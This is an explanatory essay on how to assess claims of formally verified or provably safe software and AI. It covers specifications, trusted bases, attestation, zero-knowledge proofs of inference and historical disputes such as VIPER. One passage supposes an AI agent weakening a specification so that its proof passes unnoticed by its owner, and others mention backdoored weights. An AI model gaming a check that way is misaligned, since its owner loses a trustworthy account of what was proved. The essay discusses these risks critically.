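# How to assess AI companies' claims of provable safety and verified correctness

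## What does it mean to prove that software is correct?

Formal verification means using mathematical logic to prove that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers, usually with a computer checking each step. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, but for most of that time it took too much work to use on ordinary software. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart), which took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI has greatly reduced the work required. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called OSS-Verify, in which the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had an AI agent write proofs about code from 123 open-source libraries, while a separate program checked the proofs.

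When proofs take little effort to produce, a company can more easily advertise its software as "verified", "provably correct" or "mathematically guaranteed". But a proof can only show that a program conforms to a specification, which is a precise statement of some property. As *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* puts it, the client decides whether that property amounts to "correctness".

### The parts of a guarantee

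Any formal guarantee has five parts: a specification, a model, assumptions, a proof and a checker.

Someone has to choose the specification, which is often harder than it looks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, an engineer must decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory or that items leave in the order they arrived, and whether the proof should allow for the computer running out of memory. Each choice gives a different theorem, and a vendor could call the queue "verified" after proving any one of them.

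Here, "model" means the mathematical description of the program, the machine or the surroundings that the proof is about, not an AI model. In OSS-Verify, it consists of the program's exact machine code, a formal description of the RISC-V processor that runs it, and a formal description of how Linux treats a running program. Other projects derive their model less exactly. For example, an AI may read a program in an ordinary programming language and write its own version in a proof language. If that version omits one of the original's error paths, it is a slightly different program, and Tolmach and Klaus warn that the proofs will still succeed.

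An assumption is anything the proof takes as given. Some assumptions are conditions in the theorem, such as a limit on the size of the input. Others concern the world outside it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts, so the guarantee no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

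The proof is the chain of logical steps from the definitions and assumptions to the specification. Lim and colleagues report that the proofs in OSS-Verify typically run to about 600,000 lines. Hardly anyone needs to read them, because the fifth part, the checker, is a program that checks every step.

### How a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof

The checker is normally part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the two that matter most for current AI work.

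The author, human or AI, first writes the definitions and states the theorem. The author then writes the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction on this list", "simplify" or "apply that earlier result". Each tactic generates part of a fully spelled-out proof. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks this full proof against the rules of the logic. It accepts the proof if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem may still be true after a rejection, since a better proof might exist.

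Because the kernel checks every proof, the author of a proof can be unreliable. In Lean, a faulty tactic can produce a bad proof, but the kernel still has to accept it, so the fault does not endanger the system as a whole. The same is true of an AI that writes a thousand wrong proofs before a right one. This protection depends on the kernel being sound, meaning that it never accepts something false, but kernels are programs too and can have bugs.

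Authors can also leave gaps on purpose. Lean lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and declare their own axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A proof that depends on a false axiom doesn't show that its theorem is true. Lean tracks the axioms behind each theorem, and a one-line command prints them. Three are standard and harmless; any other is an extra assumption or a sign of an unfinished proof.

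A proof the kernel accepts establishes that the stated theorem follows, but not that the theorem is the one anybody wanted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction before explaining any of its checks.

### A worked example: sorting a list

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, uses a very short program that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order. The program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first item where it belongs. Given [3, 1, 2], it sets the 3 aside, sorts [1, 2], which is already in order, and inserts the 3 at the end.

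A natural first specification for a sorting program *f* is that its output is always in ascending order:

$$\text{for every list } l,\quad \text{ascending}(f(l))$$

"Ascending" means that each item is less than or equal to the next. A list with one item or none counts as ascending, because it contains no pair in the wrong order.

The textbook leaves the short proof as an exercise. The first step is to show that inserting a number *x* into an ascending list gives an ascending list. If *x* is no larger than the first item, it goes to the front and the list is still ascending. Otherwise the first item stays where it is and *x* is inserted into the rest of the list. The rest is a shorter list, so by induction it is still ascending after the insertion, and everything in it is at least as large as the first item. The second step is to show that the whole program produces an ascending list. The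 empty list sorts to the empty list, which is ascending. If the program sorts the rest of a list correctly, then inserting the first item keeps the result ascending. The output is therefore ascending for lists of every length, and a kernel will accept the proof once someone has written it out.

A second program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list counts as ascending, so the proof takes one line, and the kernel also accepts it. A customer who gives this program [3, 1, 2] gets back an empty list, yet the vendor can truthfully describe the software as formally verified to return lists in ascending order.

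Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would shut out that program but not every impostor. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* has one that overwrites the array with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to its length. The clause that does the job is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items, each appearing the same number of times, in any order:

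$$\text{for every list } l,\quad \text{ascending}(f(l)) \ \text{ and } \ \text{permutation}(l, f(l))$$

Both incorrect programs now fail, and insertion sort passes, because inserting an item neither loses nor duplicates anything. For plain numbers, the two clauses determine the output completely, since a list has only one ascending rearrangement. But if customer records are sorted by date, two records with the same date may come out in either order, so a buyer who cares about their order needs a third clause.

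The specification also omits speed. Insertion sort can need about *n*²/2 comparisons for *n* items, or some 500 billion for a million items, and the specification permits that. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) presents a verified insertion sort whose specification also limits the number of operations. It also proves that one concrete list, [3, 1, 2], must come out as [1, 2, 3]. Small checks like this are about the best anyone can do, because no proof can show that a specification is the right one. An earlier edition of the textbook's *Insertion Sort* makes the same point, so it defines "ascending" in two ways and has the student prove that the definitions agree.

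### What the sorting proof still assumes

Even with the right specification, the theorem is about a function in Rocq's language that handles lists of unlimited length. Running the function requires translating it into machine code, so the translator and the compiler must preserve its meaning. The processor must carry out the instructions as its manual describes. The memory must be large enough and keep its contents, and no other program may overwrite them. Together with the kernel, these make up the trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on that nobody has proved.

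Real products have longer trusted bases. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026), a paper on firmware for small devices, describes an app that signs transactions on a Ledger device. The paper lists the app's logic as proved and the following as trusted: the Rocq kernel, the tool that extracts code from Rocq, a compiler and the virtual machine it targets, the Rust compiler, and the code that connects the app to the device. The verification boundary is the line between the code a proof covers and the code it does not. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, applies the term to every formally verified system.

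One experiment shows why the boundary matters. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. (Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that copied their input unchanged.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a programmer had an AI agent fuzz the code, which means running it on masses of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Over 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code, but they did turn up two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, which had not been verified. The other was in the runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program, which belongs to the trusted base.

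### Proof against testing

A test runs a program on a chosen input and records what happens. There are 2³²⁰ possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, a figure with 97 digits, so testing them all is impossible. This is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he knew the exceptions. A function that takes a single byte, for example, has only 256 possible inputs, so testing them all can prove it correct.

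Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, contrasts proofs, which make "for all" claims, with tests, which make "there exists" claims. A "for all" claim is much stronger and therefore more fragile, since a mistake in the model or the specification can invalidate all of it. A bug report claims much less, but anyone can check it by rerunning the failing input. Keles has more confidence in someone who reports a bug than in someone who reports a verified system. This view has some merit, but it bears more on how easily an outsider can check a claim than on how much the claim is worth once checked.

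Tests also run on the real compiler and the real chip, which is how the lean-zip attack reached a bug that the proofs had assumed did not exist. With TimSort, the reverse happened, and an attempted proof exposed a bug that more than a decade of heavy use had not revealed. TimSort is a sorting program from 2002 that became standard in Python, Java and Android and so ran on billions of devices. It finds stretches of the input that are already in order and keeps a list of their lengths. Its designers gave that list a small, fixed amount of space, relying on a rule that each length exceeds the sum of the next two. The code enforced the rule only for the last three entries. In 2013 de Gouw and de Boer, with colleagues, tried to prove that this was enough to keep the rule true for the whole list. The proof failed because the check was not enough, and they used the failed attempt to work out an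 input that crashed the program.

In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) report a proof that the repaired version always finishes and never throws an exception. Those are useful facts about code on billions of machines, but they don't show that the method sorts correctly, since they would also hold for a program that always returned an empty list.

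### The general form of an honest claim

Keles would like people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which object someone has verified. Filled out, such a claim has this form:

> Property P of object X, version V, holds for inputs I under assumptions A, as checked by C.

The table fills it in for the sorting program and for a typical OSS-Verify proof as Lim and colleagues describe it.

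| | Sorting program | Library in OSS-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Property P | Output is ascending and a permutation of the input | Program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion |
| Object X | The function in Rocq's language | One compiled program: the library plus a short test program that calls it |
| Version V | The chapter's text as of August 2023 | That exact compiled file; a patch needs a new specification and proof |
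| Inputs I | Every finite list of natural numbers | Every input under 64 MB |
| Assumptions A | Compiler, processor and memory, once someone runs it | The processor and Linux models match reality; the test program captures what "correct" should mean |
| Checker C | Rocq kernel | Rocq kernel |

Readers most easily overlook the object of a proof, meaning exactly what was verified. In OSS-Verify, the test program calls the library in one fixed way, so the theorem does not cover customers' programs that call it differently.

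A proof about one version of the code does not carry over to an edited version. Bhargavan (2026) writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that his company, the cryptography firm Cryspen, reruns its proofs before accepting any change. A proof's assumptions can also change. *seL4* reports that the microkernel's developers verified it from an abstract specification down to the C code, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. On some processors, they no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct, because they have since used automatic tools to prove that the compiled code matches the C.

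A reviewer can dispute a claim in this form. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists three questions that remain open after the Lean kernel has accepted every proof: whether the specification is right, whether these are the right properties to prove for this code, and what the proofs assume without proof.

### Proved, tested, certified, asserted

Companies often use "verified" to mean that a property has been proved, tested, certified or merely asserted. If it has been proved, there is a theorem, and in principle an outsider can read its statement and rerun the proof checker. If it has been tested, there is a record of inputs and results, which is evidence only for those inputs. If it has been certified, an outside auditor has compared the product, or quite often only the company's procedures, with a written standard and signed a report. That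 report may be valuable, depending on what the standard requires and how carefully the auditor checked. If the company has merely asserted the property, the claim may be true, but the only evidence is the company's word.

One product can combine several kinds of assurance. According to Bhargavan, Cryspen's library libcrux has modules that are proven functionally correct, surrounded by unverified wrappers that the company reviews and tests. Cryspen relies on careful coding to guard against attacks that recover secrets by timing computations, and offers no proof that the compiled program resists them.

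## What kinds of guarantee are AI companies selling?

Demand for formal proofs has risen because AI writes a growing share of new code, most of which nobody has verified, and because proofs now take less work to produce. According to Menlo Ventures' *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), an investor's essay, each line of code used to require 20 lines of proof. Security worries add to the demand. AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defences no longer suffice, as Anthropic argued in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

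The low price may not last. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca suspects that AI companies are selling access below cost, and that engineers may have to choose more carefully what they prove once prices rise.

### The companies and their promises

Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion, to build what it calls "verified AI". Its AI models write their output in Lean so that Lean's kernel can check it. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, wrote, "It cannot hallucinate, and it can prove its outputs are safe." The first claim is roughly true if "hallucinate" means getting a bad proof past the kernel. The second is true only where someone has defined "safe" in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes the product as giving mathematical certainty that AI-written functions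 always return the right answer. But Axiom's main results at the time were in mathematics, including a perfect score on the Putnam, a very hard university competition. Menlo Ventures reported only "early but striking signs" that the skill carried over to software.

Harmonic launched its AI model Aristotle in July 2025 as "hallucination-free". Investors later valued the company at $1.45 billion in a $120 million round, which Nvidia joined in January 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In late October 2026, Harmonic began promoting Aristotle for software and hardware too. In an example Fonseca gives, Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. Equivalence is a clear and useful property, but the faster version inherits any mistake left in the original.

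&Truth appeared on 29 October 2026 with $70 million in seed funding. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports the company's estimate that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own tools add another factor of 100. The announcement included no benchmarks. The company's chief science officer, Ilya Sergey, said that trust should rest on "independently checkable proof, not any company's word, including ours", but the speed-up estimates don't yet meet that standard. Ullrich (2026), a leading developer of Lean, announced that he had joined &Truth while keeping his post at the organisation that maintains Lean, so he now helps to run both the proof checker and a company that sells proofs for it to check.

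Sequent, a London start-up and the smallest of these companies, has made the most exact claim. It has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from depositors in one type of pool at the cryptocurrency exchange Curve, whatever the user does and in whatever order. Curve is Sequent's first paying customer, and the start-up raised $2.2 million in November 2026. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) explains that engineers state a rule in plain language, an AI searches for a proof, and the proof assistant HOL4 checks every step.

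Theorem, Anthropic's partner in OSS-Verify, has also proved that a sandbox (an enclosure for running untrusted programs) isolates what runs inside it. As Fonseca notes, the sandbox runs on xv6, an operating system written for teaching, so the result does not apply to a sandbox on Linux.

Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* explains that makers of coding agents typically use "verify" to mean that the agent ran tests, criticised its own output or had another AI model judge it.

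### Six kinds of claim

The claims on the market fall into six kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| We have proved a theorem | Axiom's and Harmonic's mathematical results | The exact statement, and a proof file that the kernel accepts without extra axioms |
| Our code has a certain property | Sequent's limit on losses in Curve's pools | A theorem that names the property, code version, inputs and assumptions, with a proof that outsiders can recheck |
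| This answer follows from the rules | A tax answer checked against the tax code | The rules, question and answer in formal language, and a checked derivation of the answer |
| Our neural network stays within bounds | An image classifier whose label survives any tiny change to the picture | A theorem about the network's exact weights that covers every input in a defined range |
| This AI model ran, or ran in this place | A receipt attached to a chatbot's reply | Signed evidence from hardware, or a cryptographic proof, that the customer can check against a known fingerprint |
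| Our AI model is safe | A general promise in an advertisement | A precise definition of "safe", a mathematical description of everything the AI model can affect, and a proof connecting them |

The start-up Pramaana Labs (2026), which advertises taking AI "from probably right to provably right", offers the third kind of guarantee, and Imandra and Amazon sell checks of the same kind. Some claims are difficult to classify. For example, Midas (2026) offers "provable correctness of AI outputs and training data", which could mean almost any of the first five kinds, and it is hard to say what theorem would show that training data is correct. A buyer has to ask which kind of evidence comes with such a claim.

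The term "verifiable AI" causes the most confusion. SiliconANGLE's headline applies it to Axiom, which sells proofs about mathematics and code. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) instead uses it for evidence that a provider carried out the computation it declared. A company can sell such evidence without proving anything about whether the model's answers are correct.

This second meaning responds to a real problem, because a customer who sends a question to a hosted AI model sees only the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed: it can send the request to a smaller AI model, use a more heavily compressed copy, cut the time spent on reasoning, or return an old answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that an attacker could also alter the reply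 on its way to the customer. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both address these problems, but they depend on very different assumptions.

### How hardware attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory. Nobody else on the machine, including its owner, should be able to read or change what runs inside. Attestation has three steps.

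1. Measurement. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of it, meaning a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells attestation for AI, measures the AI model's weights, the code of the safety checks that run beside it, the software environment and the configuration, according to Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs*.
2. Signature. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. It also signs a random number supplied for this request, so that the provider cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
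3. Check. The customer, or someone acting for the customer, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, confirms the random number and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The comparison in the third step is easy to get wrong. A hash identifies a file but doesn't indicate its quality, so the customer needs to learn from another source which hash belongs to the promised AI model. For instance, an evaluator could publish the hash after testing that exact file.

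Large AI models also run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU cannot provide the whole protected environment by itself and, according to Intel, relies on a trusted environment on the machine's main processor. The customer therefore needs valid evidence about both processors.

According to Song, the customer still has to trust the chip maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels. An attacker who extracts a signing key can produce valid reports about software that never ran. A flaw in the firmware can undermine the isolation that the report is meant to confirm. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from clues such as timing, power use or memory traffic, without breaking the encryption. These attacks matter more here than in many other uses of the technology because the provider, whose honesty is in question, often has the machine in its own building and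 has plenty of time to tamper with it.

### Lucid Computing's AI Passport

Lucid is a company of fifteen people that closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026. For each AI answer, it issues an "AI Passport", a signed receipt that identifies the model, gives the results of policy checks and includes the machine's attestation. Normally, Lucid's own verifier examines the evidence and issues the passport if the checks succeed, so the customer has to trust Lucid. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* describes how a more careful customer can download the raw evidence and check it against the chip maker's certificates. That option is valuable, particularly because Lucid also rents out the computers it attests.

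Lucid's documentation is less precise about what the hashes establish. It lists the hash of the software environment as proof of "no malicious code injection". A hash taken when the software loads shows that the expected code was loaded. But if an attacker later exploits a bug in that code, the hash can stay the same.

Lucid also offers evidence of where a machine is, using a network of "landmark nodes". PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that Nvidia's own location check estimates a machine's rough position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if it travels there and back within 10 milliseconds, the machine can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. That is enough to rule out another continent but often not a neighbouring country. A slow answer establishes very little, since the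 machine might be distant or the network might be busy.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid's researchers acknowledge that the system can attest only to enrolled hardware. It cannot reveal a hidden cluster of chips that was never enrolled.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. A provider uses one to convince a customer that the AI model it had committed to produced a given output, without revealing the model's weights. Each proof covers one run of one computation, so it differs from a theorem in a proof assistant.

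The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot later match to different weights. After answering a question, it expresses the whole calculation as equations in whole numbers modulo a prime. It must then convince the customer that it knows intermediate values that satisfy every equation, from the question to the answer. Xia and colleagues describe two techniques for doing most of this.

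The sumcheck protocol handles matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Each entry in the result is a long sum, so the provider has to prove claims of this form:

$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n) = v$$

Here *g* is a polynomial that encodes the terms of the sum. In the first round the provider sends a polynomial *g*₁ in one variable, supposedly the same sum with *x*₁ left open. The checker confirms that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v*, then picks a random number *r* and asks the provider to show that the remaining sum, with *x*₁ set to *r*, equals *g*₁(*r*). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. After the last round, the checker uses the commitments to verify a single value of *g*. A provider who starts with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of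 low degree agree at very few points, so the random choice almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim to prove. The same happens in each later round, so the final check almost certainly fails.

The second technique, a lookup, handles functions that are awkward to write as sums and products. The provider commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used appears in the table. A hash of the provider's messages can replace the checker's random choices, so the provider can write the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

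### Costs and limits in late 2026

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, gives a good idea of how much computing proofs currently require. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving needed about 72 times as much GPU time as running the AI model on an ordinary server, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

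Few providers would pay to prove every answer, but they could prove a sample. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one answer in a hundred would add roughly 70 percent to the GPU bill. The customer must choose the sample after receiving the answers, or the provider could cheat on any answer it didn't expect to be checked. If a provider substitutes a cheaper AI model for 5 percent of answers, checking 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching it.

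Other systems check a sample of the computation behind a single answer. *FlashProve-Next*, which is Song's own project despite the name, checks randomly chosen blocks. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Song acknowledges this but argues that realistic cheating is cruder, because a provider that sends a request to a cheaper AI model gets every block wrong. Stricter settings are available but require more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a spot check that requires even less computation. It commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof for an AI model of 7 billion parameters, but it reveals some of the weights to the customer.

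It is harder to establish whether the proof covers the AI model that customers actually use. Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while proof systems generally use a version converted to whole numbers. The two versions' outputs can diverge over a long answer, and Song points out that an honest provider may then be unable to prove the answer it served. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and said it had solved a problem others thought impossible. But at the same launch it declared a limit of 16,000 tokens and a reliance on whole-number arithmetic, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

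The program that checks the proofs also needs scrutiny. FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match. Gunton examines a similar case. In October 2025, the company Succinct announced that it had joined with another firm to verify core components of its zero-knowledge system, SP1 Hypercube. The work established strong properties for some parts, but reviewers later found previously unknown gaps.

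### An authentic answer can be wrong

Suppose a nurse asks a hosted AI model for a drug dose and gets a figure ten times too high. The zero-knowledge proof still passes the hospital's check, because the model the provider committed to did give that answer. A provider could also commit to a model that answers "yes" to every question and prove each reply authentic. As with the sorting program that always returned an empty list, the proof is valid but the property it proves is too weak for the customer's purpose.

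Attestation has the same limit. If someone hid a backdoor in the weights before the evaluator hashed them, the hashes will still match. An AI Passport can show that certain safety checks were running, but if those checks miss instructions for making a poison, the instructions will still come with a valid passport. Song expressly excludes the truth of what external tools return, so an AI agent that repeats a false web page can still produce a valid proof.

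Both methods are useful when someone has already tested the AI model, because a provider could otherwise submit one model for evaluation and serve another. A regulator can use them to confirm that the model in use is the one the evaluators examined. The test results then apply to the model in use, but it also has any flaws the evaluators missed.

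## What happened to earlier systems that were called proven?

People argued about the worth of program proofs long before AI could write them. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, academics began urging working programmers to prove their programs correct. Hardly any programmers paid attention, Glass (2002) recalls in *The Proof of Correctness Wars*, and the first serious attack on the idea came from other academics.

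### The 1979 attack on program proofs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". Its argument starts with mathematics, where a published proof often doesn't settle whether a theorem is true. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have read it, and other people have restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it in their own work.

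The three argued that program proofs can't go through this process because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody will ever read them. They also doubted that checking the proofs by machine would help. Any real program is complex enough to contain mistakes, they argued, so the machine would output "NOT VERIFIED" every time. If it ever did output "VERIFIED", engineers would trust the result too much and remove their other safeguards. The three called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

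The paper makes three further objections that matter for product claims:

- A customer's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate between them, and no proof can cover the translation.
- Real specifications are enormous. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates.
- Programs change constantly, and a proof about one version may not apply to another that differs by a single line.

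Edsger Dijkstra replied to an earlier conference version in 1978 with "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages". Practitioners mostly sided with the critics. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a computing manager at a services company, thanked them for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who also sent the journal a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later gave what is probably the fairest verdict. He thought the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them, because it set sensible engineering against a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, though he added that there were unfortunately quite a few of them.

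### How the objections have aged

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisited the paper because AI coding had made verification fashionable. AI agents write programs that nobody fully understands, but they also make proofs easier to produce. According to Aktagon's summary of the essay (2026), Gavran accepts that the translation of a requirement into a specification is still unverified, and that reliable systems also need peer review, layered defences and sensible economic choices. He thinks the case against automation was plausible in 1979 but is quickly weakening. He also rejects the fear that a "VERIFIED" stamp would make engineers careless, on the grounds that people who hold it are assuming the worst of engineers.

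Later work supports his view of automation. The critics complained that nobody had verified a single working system, but people have since verified many. The critics were wrong to think that someone must read a proof before anyone can rely on it, since a proof checker's kernel can check it.

Gavran may be too quick to dismiss one objection. The 1979 paper argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program are developed independently, and that in practice programmers adjust each in response to the other. Gavran answers that when the two conflict, a human decides which to change. That answer works when a human is involved, but an AI agent with permission to edit both files can get a proof accepted by weakening the specification, and the agent's owner may not notice.

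DeMillo and Lipton, two of the original critics, have not changed their minds. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they attack the hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. They argue that a machine-checked proof no human can read conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and does not improve mathematicians' understanding. They also repeat the old prediction that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Machine-checked results from 2025 and 2026 have refuted that prediction.

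Their complaint about understanding is better, but it applies more to mathematics than to software. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the idea elsewhere. A hospital that buys a verified infusion pump has little use for the ideas in the proof. It would only need to know whether the theorem had been proved, provided that somebody competent had read the theorem and its assumptions.

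### Fetzer's objection about physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea" in the same journal. His objection concerned what a proof can be about, so it would apply even if every proof were short and easy to read.

Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object about which logic can establish facts with certainty, from a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. Suppose a proof relies on the rule that the instruction ADD puts the sum of two numbers in a register. That rule is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a chip it is a prediction about how currents will behave in silicon, and only observation can support it. A proof can therefore show that a program will behave correctly if the chip follows the rules, but logic alone cannot show that the chip will follow them. Fetzer concluded that verification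 could not, even in theory, completely guarantee how a program will perform.

In March 1989, ten supporters of formal methods published a joint reply that accused Fetzer of distortion and called him "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer suggested that they ride along on missiles whose software they had verified. The two sides disagreed less than these insults suggested. The ten objected that Fetzer had attributed to the field a goal that its researchers did not have, and they did not claim that logic can guarantee how hardware behaves. Fetzer's point about hardware also applies to every use of mathematics in engineering. For example, engineers calculate whether a bridge will carry a load even though the result depends on measured properties of steel.

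As philosophy, the objection was correct but not very damaging. It is more damaging to advertising, because researchers may remember an assumption that a brochure leaves out. John Dobson and Brian Randell, two British computer scientists, joined the dispute in April 1989 with an article subtitled "Public Image and Private Reality". By then, a microprocessor was already being sold with just the kind of claim Fetzer had in mind.

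### VIPER, the microprocessor sold as proved

Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for jobs in which a fault could kill people, such as controlling aircraft or nuclear power stations. They kept the chip simple so that it would be easier to reason about. Publicity described VIPER as the first commercially available microprocessor with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it.

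The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. A full proof would have connected the first level to the last without a break.

| Level | What it describes | Connection to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | What each instruction does to the registers and memory | The starting point |
| Major-state machine | The sequence of steps by which the chip carries out an instruction | Complete proof, checked in the proof assistant HOL |
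| Block model | The registers, the arithmetic unit and the connections between them | Partial proof in HOL |
| Gate level | The logic gates in the circuit | Simulation and informal checking of the separate blocks |

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge carried out both HOL proofs. The complete one concerns the second level, which is still far from a circuit. In her report on the block model, she described that proof as only partially complete and included a section warning against careless use of the word "verification".

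Cohn developed the warning in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). People would like to prove that a chip does what its designers intended, she wrote, but logic cannot be applied to either the chip or the intention. The intention is in the designers' minds, and although they can write it down formally, nobody can prove that they wrote it down accurately. The chip is a material object, which people can observe and measure but cannot verify. A proof only relates one description to another. This is close to Fetzer's argument, and Cohn had done the proving herself. She also warned that the word "verified" must not give anyone a false sense of security.

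Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt of Computational Logic, a verification company in Texas, carried out the outside review, which NASA published in 1991. They found no complete proof that the gate-level design implemented the top-level specification. Cohn's finished proof had no formal connection to the lower-level work, which did not address how the chip resets or what it does when memory fails to respond in time. The specification also did not represent external events, and it was no use for proving general properties of programs that would run on VIPER. The reviewers judged that the designers had verified the chip in the hardware engineer's traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking.

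Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had a licence from the ministry to sell VIPER technology. In January 1991 it sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that nobody had proved that the design correctly implemented its specification. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went out of business before the court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what a seller may call a proof, and later disputes have had to rely on the general law of misleading claims. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described the dispute in a 1991 article in *Nature* and later in his book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

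MacKenzie stresses that nobody had found a bug in the VIPER chips, whose design had been tested and analyzed exceptionally thoroughly. The two sides mostly agreed about what work the designers and Cohn had done, but disagreed about whether it amounted to a proof. Some of VIPER's defenders used "proof" to mean an argument good enough to convince a competent mathematician, roughly as De Millo and colleagues had, while the critics meant a complete chain of formal steps. In 1991 the ministry issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that called the critics' kind "formal proof" and the defenders' kind "rigorous argument". Charter would have had a much weaker complaint if VIPER's publicity had made that distinction.

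### What the seL4 proof achieved

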